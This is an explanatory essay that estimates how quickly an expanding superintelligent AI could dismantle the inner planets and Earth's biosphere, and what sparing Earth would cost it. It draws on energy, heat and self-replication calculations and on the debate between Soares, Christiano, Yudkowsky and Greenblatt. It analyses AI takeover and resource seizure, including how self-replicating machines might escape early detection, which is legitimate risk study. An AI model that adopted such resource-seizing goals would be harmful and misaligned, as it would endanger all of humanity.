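# How fast an expanding AI could consume the inner solar system, and what sparing Earth would cost it

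## What the inner solar system holds and what it takes to move it

An expanding optimizer is an agent that pursues its goals by acquiring as much matter and energy as it can. In writing on AI risk, the agent is usually a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, with goals its makers did not intend. More material and power would help with almost any large goal, so such a system would have a use for the planets and the Sun whatever it wanted. How soon could it use them up, and would it lose much by leaving Earth alone?

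Most of the debate has been about the second question, how much an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to humanity would kill everyone in the course of taking resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that sparing people would take so few resources that even a faint preference for it would be enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an indifferent agent does not give up even small amounts of resources. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a position closer to Christiano's in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

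All four rely on quantities such as amounts of sunlight and lengths of delay. The engineering research behind them is mostly older than the dispute and usually concerns human or alien civilisations, but the same physics applies to an AI. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how humans could send probes to every reachable galaxy, because if this were easy, the absence of visible aliens would be harder to explain.

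### Where the matter is

Four figures describe each body well enough for a first estimate: its mass, its escape speed, its binding energy, and the time the Sun's entire output would take to supply that energy. Escape speed is the minimum speed at which an object thrown from the surface never falls back. Binding energy is the least energy that will pull a body apart against its own gravity and scatter the pieces too widely to fall together again. Dividing binding energy by solar luminosity, the Sun's total power output of 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, gives the time.

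*Planetary Fact Sheets*, an archive of NASA's reference values, supplies the data for the Sun and the planets. The Moon's mass and radius and the solar luminosity come from physics.info's *Astronomical Data*, and the Moon's escape speed comes from the British Astronomical Association's *Sun Moon Planets*. The energies and times follow from the formula 3GM²/5R, which treats each body as a sphere of uniform density.

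| Body | Mass (kg) | Escape speed (km/s) | Binding energy (J) | Time at full solar luminosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1.99 × 10³⁰ | 617.6 | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ | 19 million years |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 4.3 | 1.79 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 10.4 | 1.57 × 10³² | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 11.2 | 2.24 × 10³² | 6.8 days |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 2.4 | 1.24 × 10²⁹ | 5.4 minutes |
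| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 5.0 | 4.86 × 10³⁰ | 3.5 hours |

Earth, Venus, Mars, Mercury and the Moon have a combined mass of 11.9 × 10²⁴ kg. Earth accounts for half of that, Venus for 41 per cent, and the other three for 9 per cent together. An agent that wanted large amounts of planetary rock but spared Earth would give up half of this mass and work mainly with Venus. That is a larger sacrifice than one might expect from the claim that Earth is a speck in the solar system.

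The claim is true of the solar system as a whole. Jupiter has 160 times the combined mass of the five rocky bodies, though it is mostly hydrogen and helium, and the Sun has about 167,000 times their mass. The essay *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Deliberately removing matter from a star is called star lifting, and the first row of the table gives some idea of the difficulty. Taking the Sun apart would require millions of years of its own output, compared with a week of that output for Earth.

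### The energy to pull a planet apart

The binding energy formula comes from imagining that someone peels a planet like an onion, carrying each layer off to a great distance before starting on the next. Suppose the density ρ is the same throughout. When the planet has shrunk to radius r, the remaining ball has mass m = (4/3)πρr³, and the next layer down, of thickness dr, has mass dm = 4πρr² dr. A sphere attracts things outside it as though all its mass sat at the centre. Lifting the layer to infinity therefore costs

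G m dm / r = (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr,

where G is the gravitational constant. Adding up all the layers, from r = 0 to the full radius R, gives (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. The density is the total mass M divided by the volume, or 3M/4πR³, and putting that in leaves

U = 3GM² / 5R.

The energy needed to dismantle a planet depends on the square of its mass, so large planets are much harder to dismantle than small ones. Earth has 18 times the mass of Mercury and needs 125 times the energy.

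Because escape speed v satisfies v² = 2GM/R, the binding energy can also be written as (3/10)Mv². Removing the first kilogram from an intact planet takes ½v² joules. The average per kilogram for dismantling the whole planet is three-fifths of that, because the pull weakens as the planet shrinks. On Mercury, the first kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, the figure that Armstrong and Sandberg also use, and the average kilogram takes 5.4. On Earth, the first takes 63 megajoules and the average 38.

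Real planets are denser toward the centre, which raises their binding energy somewhat. Earth's, calculated from seismic measurements of its interior, is 2.49 × 10³² joules, which is 11 per cent above the uniform-density value and equal to seven and a half days of the Sun's output. The correction is much larger for the Sun because so much of its mass lies near the core. A standard textbook model of such a star replaces the factor of 3/5 with 3/2, which raises the Sun's binding energy from 19 million years of its output to 47 million.

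These energies are minimums, because they leave out crushing and smelting the rock, steering the products into useful orbits around the Sun, and all losses. Armstrong and Sandberg, for instance, assume that only a tenth of the available energy goes to launching material off Mercury. The rest goes to breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing, or waste.

### Why the Sun's full output has to come first

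Dismantling a planet within a human lifetime takes far more sunlight than falls on it, and no operation would start with the Sun's whole output. An operation on Mercury that ran only on the sunlight striking the planet would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and would need more than 330,000 years to collect energy equal to Mercury's binding energy. Earth is larger but farther from the Sun, so it receives almost the same power, but collecting its binding energy would take about 41 million years.

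The usual proposal is to collect the light in open space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might use a planet's material to surround its star and harness the radiation. Many people took this to mean a rigid ball, but Dyson soon clarified that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible" (quoted in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021). He described numerous smaller objects in orbit, each collecting a little of the light. This arrangement is called a Dyson swarm, and each object in it is a collector. The field uses its terms loosely, and *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) applies "Dyson sphere" to any collection of artificial material around a star that produces significant waste heat, whatever its shape.

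Collectors in a swarm shade one another, and builders must coordinate their orbits to avoid collisions. But a swarm works before it is finished, which a shell would not do even if somebody could build one. The first collectors deliver power as soon as they reach orbit, and the builders can use that power to mine material for more. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that such a loop would take 31 years to mine all of Mercury.

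### Growth by doubling

A loop of this kind grows exponentially, and so does any industry that makes its own equipment. The basic unit is the replicator, a machine or factory that builds copies of itself from local material. The first set of equipment is the seed. If the industry doubles in size every T years, then the time it takes to grow from a starting mass to a final mass is

time = T × log₂(final mass / starting mass).

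The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings. A seed of 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes, roughly the mass of three Empire State Buildings) must grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to reach the mass of Mercury, which is a little over 48 doublings. That takes about eleven months if the mass doubles every week, four years if it doubles every month, and 48 years if it doubles every year.

How long this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time, T. Going from Mercury's mass to Earth's adds only about four doublings, and starting with a seed a thousand times lighter adds ten, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month. Estimates of T differ wildly. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a self-copying space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. Its replicator weighed 500 tons and needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. If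 every copy kept copying itself, they would need about 59 doublings, or 30,000 years, to match Mercury's mass.

At the other extreme, fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that matter can organise itself that fast under some conditions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats the comparison as weak evidence on its own, since nobody knows whether it applies to AI-run industry. Unlike a fly, which finds its food ready-made, a factory on Mercury would have to make its own metals, motors and processors from rock.

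The formula also assumes that T stays constant, which is least likely to hold during the last few doublings. Ten doublings before the end of the Mercury example, the industry has a thousandth of the planet's mass. In the final month, it must take in half of Mercury. Any shortage of a rare element, power, or room to get rid of heat that was negligible at the start has to appear by then.

### Getting rid of the heat

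Getting rid of heat is the limit that physics makes hardest to avoid. Motors, furnaces and computers eventually turn all the energy they use into heat. Lifting rock is a partial exception, because some of the energy stays in the lifted rock as gravitational energy, but the energy the launcher wastes still becomes heat. In a vacuum, no air or water can carry heat away, so it must leave as radiation. A finished swarm must also radiate away all the energy it consumes, unless it sends some out of the system in an orderly form such as radio waves (*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, 2023).

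The Stefan–Boltzmann law fixes how much a surface can radiate. For an ideal black surface of area A at absolute temperature T (not the doubling time this time),

P = σAT⁴,

with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A square metre at 300 K, about room temperature, gives off 460 watts. At 600 K it gives off sixteen times as much, and at 1,000 K some 57 kilowatts. The fourth power helps the engineer who can tolerate hot machinery. It also works in reverse: forcing sixteen times the heat through the same surface only doubles its temperature, but a factor of a million multiplies it by 32.

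A swarm can shed its heat fairly easily. Collectors that completely surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance would absorb about 9,100 watts per square metre. If they radiated the same amount outward, they would settle near 630 K, which is hot for electronics but harmless to steel.

A planet being dismantled has to handle much more power per unit of surface area. In the last month of the four-year schedule above, industry removes the final half of Mercury. The lifting alone takes 5.6 × 10²⁹ joules, an average of 2 × 10²³ watts. A large swarm could supply this, since it is less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. But even if the launchers were so efficient that only one per cent of that power turned to heat in the ground, and that heat were spread over the whole surface Mercury still has when the month begins, it would hold the ground at about 5,300 K. That is close to the 5,772 K of the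 Sun's surface and hot enough to boil both the rock and the launchers.

So the doubling formula can yield a schedule that the heat law rules out. To avoid this, an agent could work more slowly, smelt elsewhere, or build radiators with far more area than the planet. Each option changes the timetable, and an estimate that gives only a doubling time leaves out the heat limit.

### Designing what no one can yet build

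The machines discussed here do not exist, and the method for analyzing them is exploratory engineering. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, coined the term for designing systems that present manufacturing cannot build but known physics allows. According to LessWrong's entry *exploratory engineering*, such a design leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product, as ordinary design does.

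Drexler's favourite precedent is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that people in the early twentieth century understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large vehicles. According to Epoch AI, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion in 1903 and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough to carry a rocket out of Earth's gravity, whereas gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around nearly the whole world.

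Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because they came true, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. Rockets are also a favorable example because Tsiolkovsky's conclusion rested on one equation and a few properties of fuels, while a plan to dismantle a planet needs mining, refining, launching, power transmission and self-copying to all work at once. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most of their steps have alternatives, so the failure of one design would not defeat the whole plan. That is a fair reply for individual machines, but it is less convincing for a constraint like heat, which every alternative has to meet.

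Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge a second weakness, that it is much easier to show something is compatible with known physics than to show people could plausibly achieve it. They therefore assume that anything possible in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that machines can take over any task that people can perform. Bacteria and acorns copy themselves, so self-copying machines should be possible, and with full automation, scale alone is no longer a fundamental obstacle. Both assumptions are reasonable over the "next few millennia", the period the two have in mind for replicators and AI, but neither includes a date.

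The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection against Drexler. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that physical law permits the advanced nanotechnology Drexler describes, but denies that this shows how soon it will arrive. He guessed that 27 years of work had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the way, leaving one to three centuries to go. A commenter replied that the estimate holds if human minds do the work, but that with sophisticated machine intelligence it would be quite reasonable to expect progress to accelerate.

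Much of the case for a fast expansion rests on that answer, but Epoch AI says hardly anyone has worked it out. People have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. The group proposes choosing one technology, assuming a number of AI workers with given abilities, and estimating the time or resources they would need. To answer the objection that no one can model a superintelligence, it reasons from less capable systems. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

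The inference is sound within limits, and it lets exploratory engineering set an upper bound on how long the work must take. If a workable design finishes in 31 years with its assumed seed and automation, a more capable agent starting with the same equipment could finish at least as soon, and possibly much sooner. The 31 years don't include the time the agent would need to invent that equipment, and they are not a valid upper bound if the design overlooks a limit such as how fast hot rock can cool.

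## Robot industry growing on Earth's surface

An AI that set out to take planets apart would need some industry to start from, and the largest available is Earth's existing economy, with its mines, smelters, chip plants and power grids. This industry cannot currently double every year, because new factories need workers and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could do those jobs, factories could supply everything needed to build more factories, and the economy as a whole would become self-replicating.

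### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides this growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems can do the thinking but have few robots, so they direct human workers in real time through cameras and microphones the workers carry. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, and people who have lost office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives Forethought's estimate of about ten times today's physical output, a one-time increase for which it gives no doubling time.

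In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making more robots. They are built by a network of factories that can copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make other machines. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, based on two calculations. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would need roughly two years to produce as much value as their equipment is worth. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four. The second calculation uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, because it works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It pays for itself in five months. But its price assumes that owners spread the cost of their factories over a decade,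 and a robot population that doubled in five months would need new factories within weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to a year or less because AI would replace the expensive engineers.

Forethought's calculations are rough, and its estimates of the doubling time range from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of one appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years.

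The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and Forethought expects doublings in days or weeks. It cites fruit flies as evidence, and also rats, which are stronger and cleverer and can double their numbers in about six weeks. A second argument extrapolates from experience curves, which track how costs fall as cumulative production rises. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as anyone has built. As production grew to that level, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on the most aggressive. The method is a poor guide to what factories can do, because it can produce a doubling time of less than a second,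 but the cautious estimate at least shows that growth could speed up a great deal before the planet ran out of room.

### Doubling yearly with the machinery of 2017

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did the second-stage calculation with much better data in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. He used government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One can use these tables to compute the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

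Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and replaced all the workers with capital. The calculation assumes no new technology. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year. A $425,000 share of a data centre does the cognitive work of more than a hundred people. With plants running at emergency levels, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 per year, doubling in ten to eleven months. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

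The rate applies to an economy already built for growth, with more machine tools and steel and fewer restaurants than today's. It is therefore a poor guide to the first few years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that after full automation, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again.

### A solar grid that repays itself in days

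Energy is the tightest constraint on this growth. If the 2017 economy ran on solar electricity, its power sector would need 1.6 years of output to replace itself, far more than any other sector. Binder's LessWrong post *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how short that time could become with decades of engineering but no atomically precise manufacturing.

Binder's measure is the energy payback time, P, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If all its output goes into building more of the same, the system's growth rate is at most 1/P, so doubling takes at least 0.69 P. A present-day solar farm has a P of about a year. Most of the material in its panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months does not need them to last that long, so Binder designs every part to last one year.

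The remaining panel is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and nearly everything else is plastic sheet and moisture barrier. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

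Building the equipment to move and store power takes more energy than building the panels that collect it. For a grid that carries power 1,000 km and stores some for the night, each watt of average supply takes 0.15 megajoules to make the panels, 0.57 to make the cables, converters and pylons, and 0.17 to make the batteries. The batteries charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy, but the ore takes almost no energy to obtain. The total is 0.90 megajoules per watt, which gives an energy payback time of 10.4 days. If every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

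Two corrections follow. The builders must spend energy on smelting and hauling before the first watt arrives, and at these speeds even a two-day lag matters. The factories also need energy to build. A slow economy can spread that over decades of production, but in an economy growing at rate λ the average piece of equipment is only 1/λ old. Binder therefore writes the full payback time as

P = P₀ + Bλ,

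where P₀ is the 10.4 days for the grid itself. B adds up 36 industrial processes, multiplying each one's share of the payback time by the time its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Aluminium smelting contributes most. A smelting pot takes 2.6 terajoules to build and turns out metal embodying 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. Over all the processes B comes to 154 days squared. Setting λ equal to 1/P gives

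Bλ² + P₀λ − 1 = 0,

and the solution is 0.054 per day, a doubling every 13 days. The lags raise it to 16.

Binder's other designs, which vary the distance and leave out storage, double in 9 to 23 days. Even with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is a month or less. Using today's factories instead of his lighter ones, he calculated a doubling time of 32 days. This estimate is more reliable than the 16-day one because nobody has built the lighter factories, which are design targets he worked out with an AI model's help.

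These limits apply only to the energy sector. They show that an energy shortage would not stop an economy from doubling in about a month. Binder acknowledges that vehicles, robots and silicon chips have longer supply chains and might hold growth back more.

### Ore, chips and the time it takes to test things

Mining is probably the weakest objection to rapid growth, although it is the most familiar. It makes up only about one per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the rest very much. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per unit of output over the first several doublings, which would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77. Oil is a tighter constraint, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what is left. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels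 or nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time toward two years.

Some elements could run short sooner. The perovskite film needs caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out when the grid reaches about 100 terawatts. That is two and a half doublings from humanity's current use of about 18 terawatts, or 40 days at Binder's fastest pace for the long-distance grid. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks a cell without caesium should be possible, but someone would have to develop one before reserves run out. Tin runs short near 1,000 terawatts, and copper only when panels cover most of the land. Electronics also use small amounts of gold and silver. A commenter under Binder's first post calculated that extracting today's output of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy, but granted that industry would economise long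 before paying that.

Another commenter thought advanced chips would be the real bottleneck, perhaps at the fourth doubling if not the first, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that extra capacity can make up for long lead times, but he admitted he had not looked at chips in detail. The objection is still open, because his tables show how much equipment each industry holds, not how quickly new factories could start making the most difficult machines.

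Testing could also cause delays. Binder's battery depends on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in the laboratory but would have to last a year, and faster thinking does not shorten a year-long trial. Fast growth makes durability less important, however. If the grid doubles every 16 days, only about two per cent of it is more than three months old, so it would lose little capacity if parts failed at that age. A few thousand hours of testing might therefore be enough. Inventing what nobody has yet designed causes a more serious delay. Forethought concedes that some research may not speed up until industrial growth has begun, because the experiments need large physical facilities.

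Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that hardly anyone estimates how hard such technologies are to develop. Its example is the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AI systems to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of vastly outnumbering and outclassing human researchers. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the kind of work it wants, Binder's solar grid. Even Binder assumes abundant robots and does not estimate how long the AI would need to produce them.

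The animal comparisons cannot fill that gap, and Binder's physics suggests they overstate the final speed. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or move energy across a continent. Nanotechnology that did those things would need the same conductors and batteries as Binder's grid, so it would still take weeks to double. By this reasoning, Forethought's "weeks" is a reasonable guess for the third stage. Its "days" might be achievable, at several days per doubling, but only by an industry that used all its power where it collected it.

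Some readers doubt that anyone would want such growth. One of Binder's commenters asked, "Who is buying a car every other day?" Another person, reposting Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast, thought Binder's analyses had shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that he had said very little about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of a forecast about human societies, where voters and shoppers influence what gets built, but it matters less for an expanding optimizer, which would build factories for its own ends and need no customers.

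### How much heat a living Earth can shed

On Earth, too, heat from industry can leave only as radiation. Humanity's 18 terawatts, spread over the whole surface, come to 0.035 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), put net human-caused forcing, the extra heating that people have imposed on the planet, at about 2.7 watts per square metre in 2019. Greenhouse gases alone account for more than 3, but particles in polluted air offset part of that by reflecting sunlight. Waste heat is negligible today, at about 1/76 of the 2019 net forcing, but it would match that forcing after a little more than six doublings. For scale, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, and the planet is still taking in more energy than it gives off.

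Robert Freitas, who designed the slow space probe of 1980, reached almost the same limit in a different way. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he took 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre, as a fairly generous maximum for all the machinery on Earth. He noted that climatologists had speculated that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps.

The runaway greenhouse, which would boil away the oceans, lies far above this. A warming planet normally radiates more heat until the warming stops. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain how water vapour can prevent this. As the surface heats up, the oceans evaporate and the air becomes so thick with vapour that infrared light escapes only from a layer high above the ground. The properties of water fix the temperature of that layer. Further heating adds vapour below the layer but doesn't change its temperature,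 so the planet radiates no more than before. If the planet takes in more energy than that limit, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 K and glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide almost certainly cannot push Earth this far. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to leave but doesn't supply any. Enough waste heat could push Earth this far, because it adds to the amount of heat that has to leave.

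The amount of added heat needed to trigger a runaway greenhouse depends on the model. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Goldblatt and Watson give calculated limits of 290 and 310 for outgoing radiation. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of 280 to 310, and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites one result as low as 276. These limits leave room for 36 to 70 watts per square metre of new heat, or ten to eleven doublings from today. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) uses a three-dimensional climate model and finds a threshold of 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, against 341 now. At Earth's present reflectivity, the extra sunlight would add only about 24 watts of absorbed heat, which is nine and a half doublings. This estimate is probably lower because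 a warming planet loses ice and absorbs a larger share of its sunlight, which is not counted when today's absorbed sunlight is subtracted from the outgoing limit.

| New heat added to Earth | Watts per m² | Total power (W) | Doublings from today | Time at 16 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 0.035 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 0 | – |
| Maximum set by Freitas in 1999 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 | 93 days |
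| Equal to net human-caused forcing in 2019 | 2.7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 | 100 days |
| Runaway, three-dimensional model | 24 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.4 | 150 days |
| Runaway, simpler models | 36–70 | 1.8–3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10–11 | 160–175 days |

At one doubling a year, the number of doublings is also the number of years.

These counts apply in full to fossil fuels, fission, fusion, and power that satellites collect in space and beam down. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, which concerns planets heated from within by tides, notes that heat released inside a planet has to escape however reflective the planet is. The same is true of heat from a fusion reactor.

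Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than what they cover, and only in proportion to the difference. At a sunny site, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, a panel that absorbs ten percentage points more light than the soil would add 20 watts of heat per square metre while producing 40 watts of electricity. A fusion plant supplying the same electricity would release at least 40 watts of heat, and more if it lost energy in conversion.

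But solar panels need land, and Binder estimates that covering all of it would yield 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is 8.4 doublings from today and still less than Forethought's 10¹⁴ robots would use. The darker surface would add nearly 6 watts per square metre to the planet's heating, about twice the net human-caused forcing of 2019, and little could grow under the panels. Covering a tenth of the land would allow five doublings and cause much less warming. Solar power therefore avoids most of the heat problem, but lack of land would limit the economy to about the same size as heat would.

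An agent that did not care about plants could make room for more industrial heat by shading the planet. Freitas dismissed giant sunscreens because they would devastate photosynthesis. Blocking all sunlight would free 240 watts per square metre for industry. Power use would reach that limit in under thirteen doublings from today's level, only about two doublings after the runaway threshold.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

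Heat also limits how fast tiny replicators could turn living things into copies of themselves, the scenario nanotechnologists have feared most. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) examines this speed. Living matter is the natural target because it supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains very little usable energy.

Freitas assumes a replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. Without the heat limit, the descendants of a single replicator could use up all the carbon in the biosphere in a little over two hours. Spreading on the wind from one place would take about a month, but releasing replicators at a million sites would cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow the copying by a factor of up to 41.

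The heat limit is far more severe. Freitas considers the last doubling, when the machines convert the remaining half of the biosphere, and finds the shortest time it can take without pushing Earth above a temperature T:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

Here E is the heat the machines release, R is Earth's radius, ε is how well the surface radiates (0.97 in his calculation), and S is the incoming sunlight. He assumes that building the machines releases 100 megajoules per kilogram. If the average temperature may rise by only about 4 °C, the last doubling takes about 20 months. It takes four months if the limit is 300 K, and about twelve days if the limit is the boiling point of water.

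With a ceiling of 300 K, the machines reach the limit when they weigh only 0.001 per cent as much as the biosphere. After that they can build no more than a fixed amount per day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings take seven months instead of half an hour.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months covers only the final doubling, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited period lasts twice as long. But he also overstates the heat. He applies the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of biomass, although he defines the figure per kilogram of finished product and expects less than a quarter of the biomass to become machines. Counting only the machines built in the last doubling cuts the heat almost ninefold. With both corrections, the estimate falls from 20 months to four or five. Much more efficient chemistry would shorten it further. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram,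 which Drexler considered possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the planet's water, though Freitas knew of no design that could do it.

Freitas asked whether people would have time to respond to an attack by self-replicating machines. He concluded that a slow attack would leave time to find it and that a fast one would be detectable by its heat. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, replied that the machines need not convert everything at once. They could turn a tenth of the living matter around them into copies, store the rest, and do the heat-producing chemistry later. This would be as bad for the organisms as complete conversion, and it could spread ten times as fast. The key figure is the minimum energy needed to kill, which nobody in the exchange calculated. McCluskey also doubted that detecting an attack early would be enough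 to stop it, since people can notice wildfires early and still fail to stop them.

The heat limit slows the consumption of the biosphere but does little to protect the creatures in it. It caps industry only for an agent that wants to keep Earth habitable. Such an agent could let power use on the ground double five or six times from today's level before it had to slow down or build its next factories somewhere without oceans or a climate to preserve, the nearest such place being the Moon.

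## A self-copying factory on the Moon

The Moon's soil contains iron, aluminium and silicon, which machines could use to build a factory. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team together at the University of Santa Clara to design a factory that could land on the Moon and copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

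### A hundred tonnes that build another hundred

The seed weighs 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Its robots level the ground and melt the soil with focused sunlight, making basalt slabs for a round floor 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant uses hydrofluoric acid to separate metals and silicon from the soil. Other machines cast parts from basalt, iron and aluminium, and lasers cut the most precise ones. Assembly robots put the parts together under a roof of solar cells.

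The chemical plant is usually the heaviest item, at 15 to 76 tonnes. The solar roof weighs 22 tonnes, the paving robots 12 and the central computer about 2. Estimates of the total mass range from 63 to 146 tonnes. Estimates of the power needed range from 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The team called these numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

The team assumed a replication time of one year and then checked that the masses were consistent with it. After a year of setting up, the number of factories N after T years follows

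T = 1 + log₂N.

These are "working years". The team counts each one as two calendar years in its growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The factory therefore doubles every two calendar years.

The study's boldest claim is that output could reach a million tonnes a year after ten years and about four billion after 18, which was then humanity's entire industrial output. These are working years too, so the calendar figures are 20 and 36. The claim also assumes that all existing factories help build each new one, so it can start work sooner. N factories then need only 1/N of a working year to build another, and the industry grows 2.7-fold per working year instead of doubling. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after ten working years is 51,200 tonnes a year, about a twenty-fourth as much.

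### Why the last few per cent of parts are the hardest

Closure is the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent was achievable. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team aimed for full closure of materials and parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the plan included a seven-tonne plant for making chips on the Moon.

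The missing few per cent matter because imports have to grow as fast as the factory. If a fixed share of every new machine comes from Earth, the factory can add no more mass than the imports divided by that share. At 96 per cent closure, each tonne shipped supports 25 tonnes of new factory. Even at 99.9999 per cent, an industry with the mass of Mercury would need 330 trillion tonnes from Earth.

Rare elements are one obstacle to closing the gap. Suppose an element makes up a fraction O of the factory and a fraction I of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers a fraction E of what it processes. For each kilogram of factory, the robots must then dig

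R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil. The team set E at 93 per cent. In a factory with the composition of American industry in the 1970s, aluminium is 4 per cent of the mass. It is nearly 7 per cent of the soil, so R is only 0.6. Copper is 1.4 per cent of the factory but 14 parts per million of the soil, which makes R about 1,030. One batch of soil can yield every element in turn, so the element with the highest R decides how much the robots must dig.

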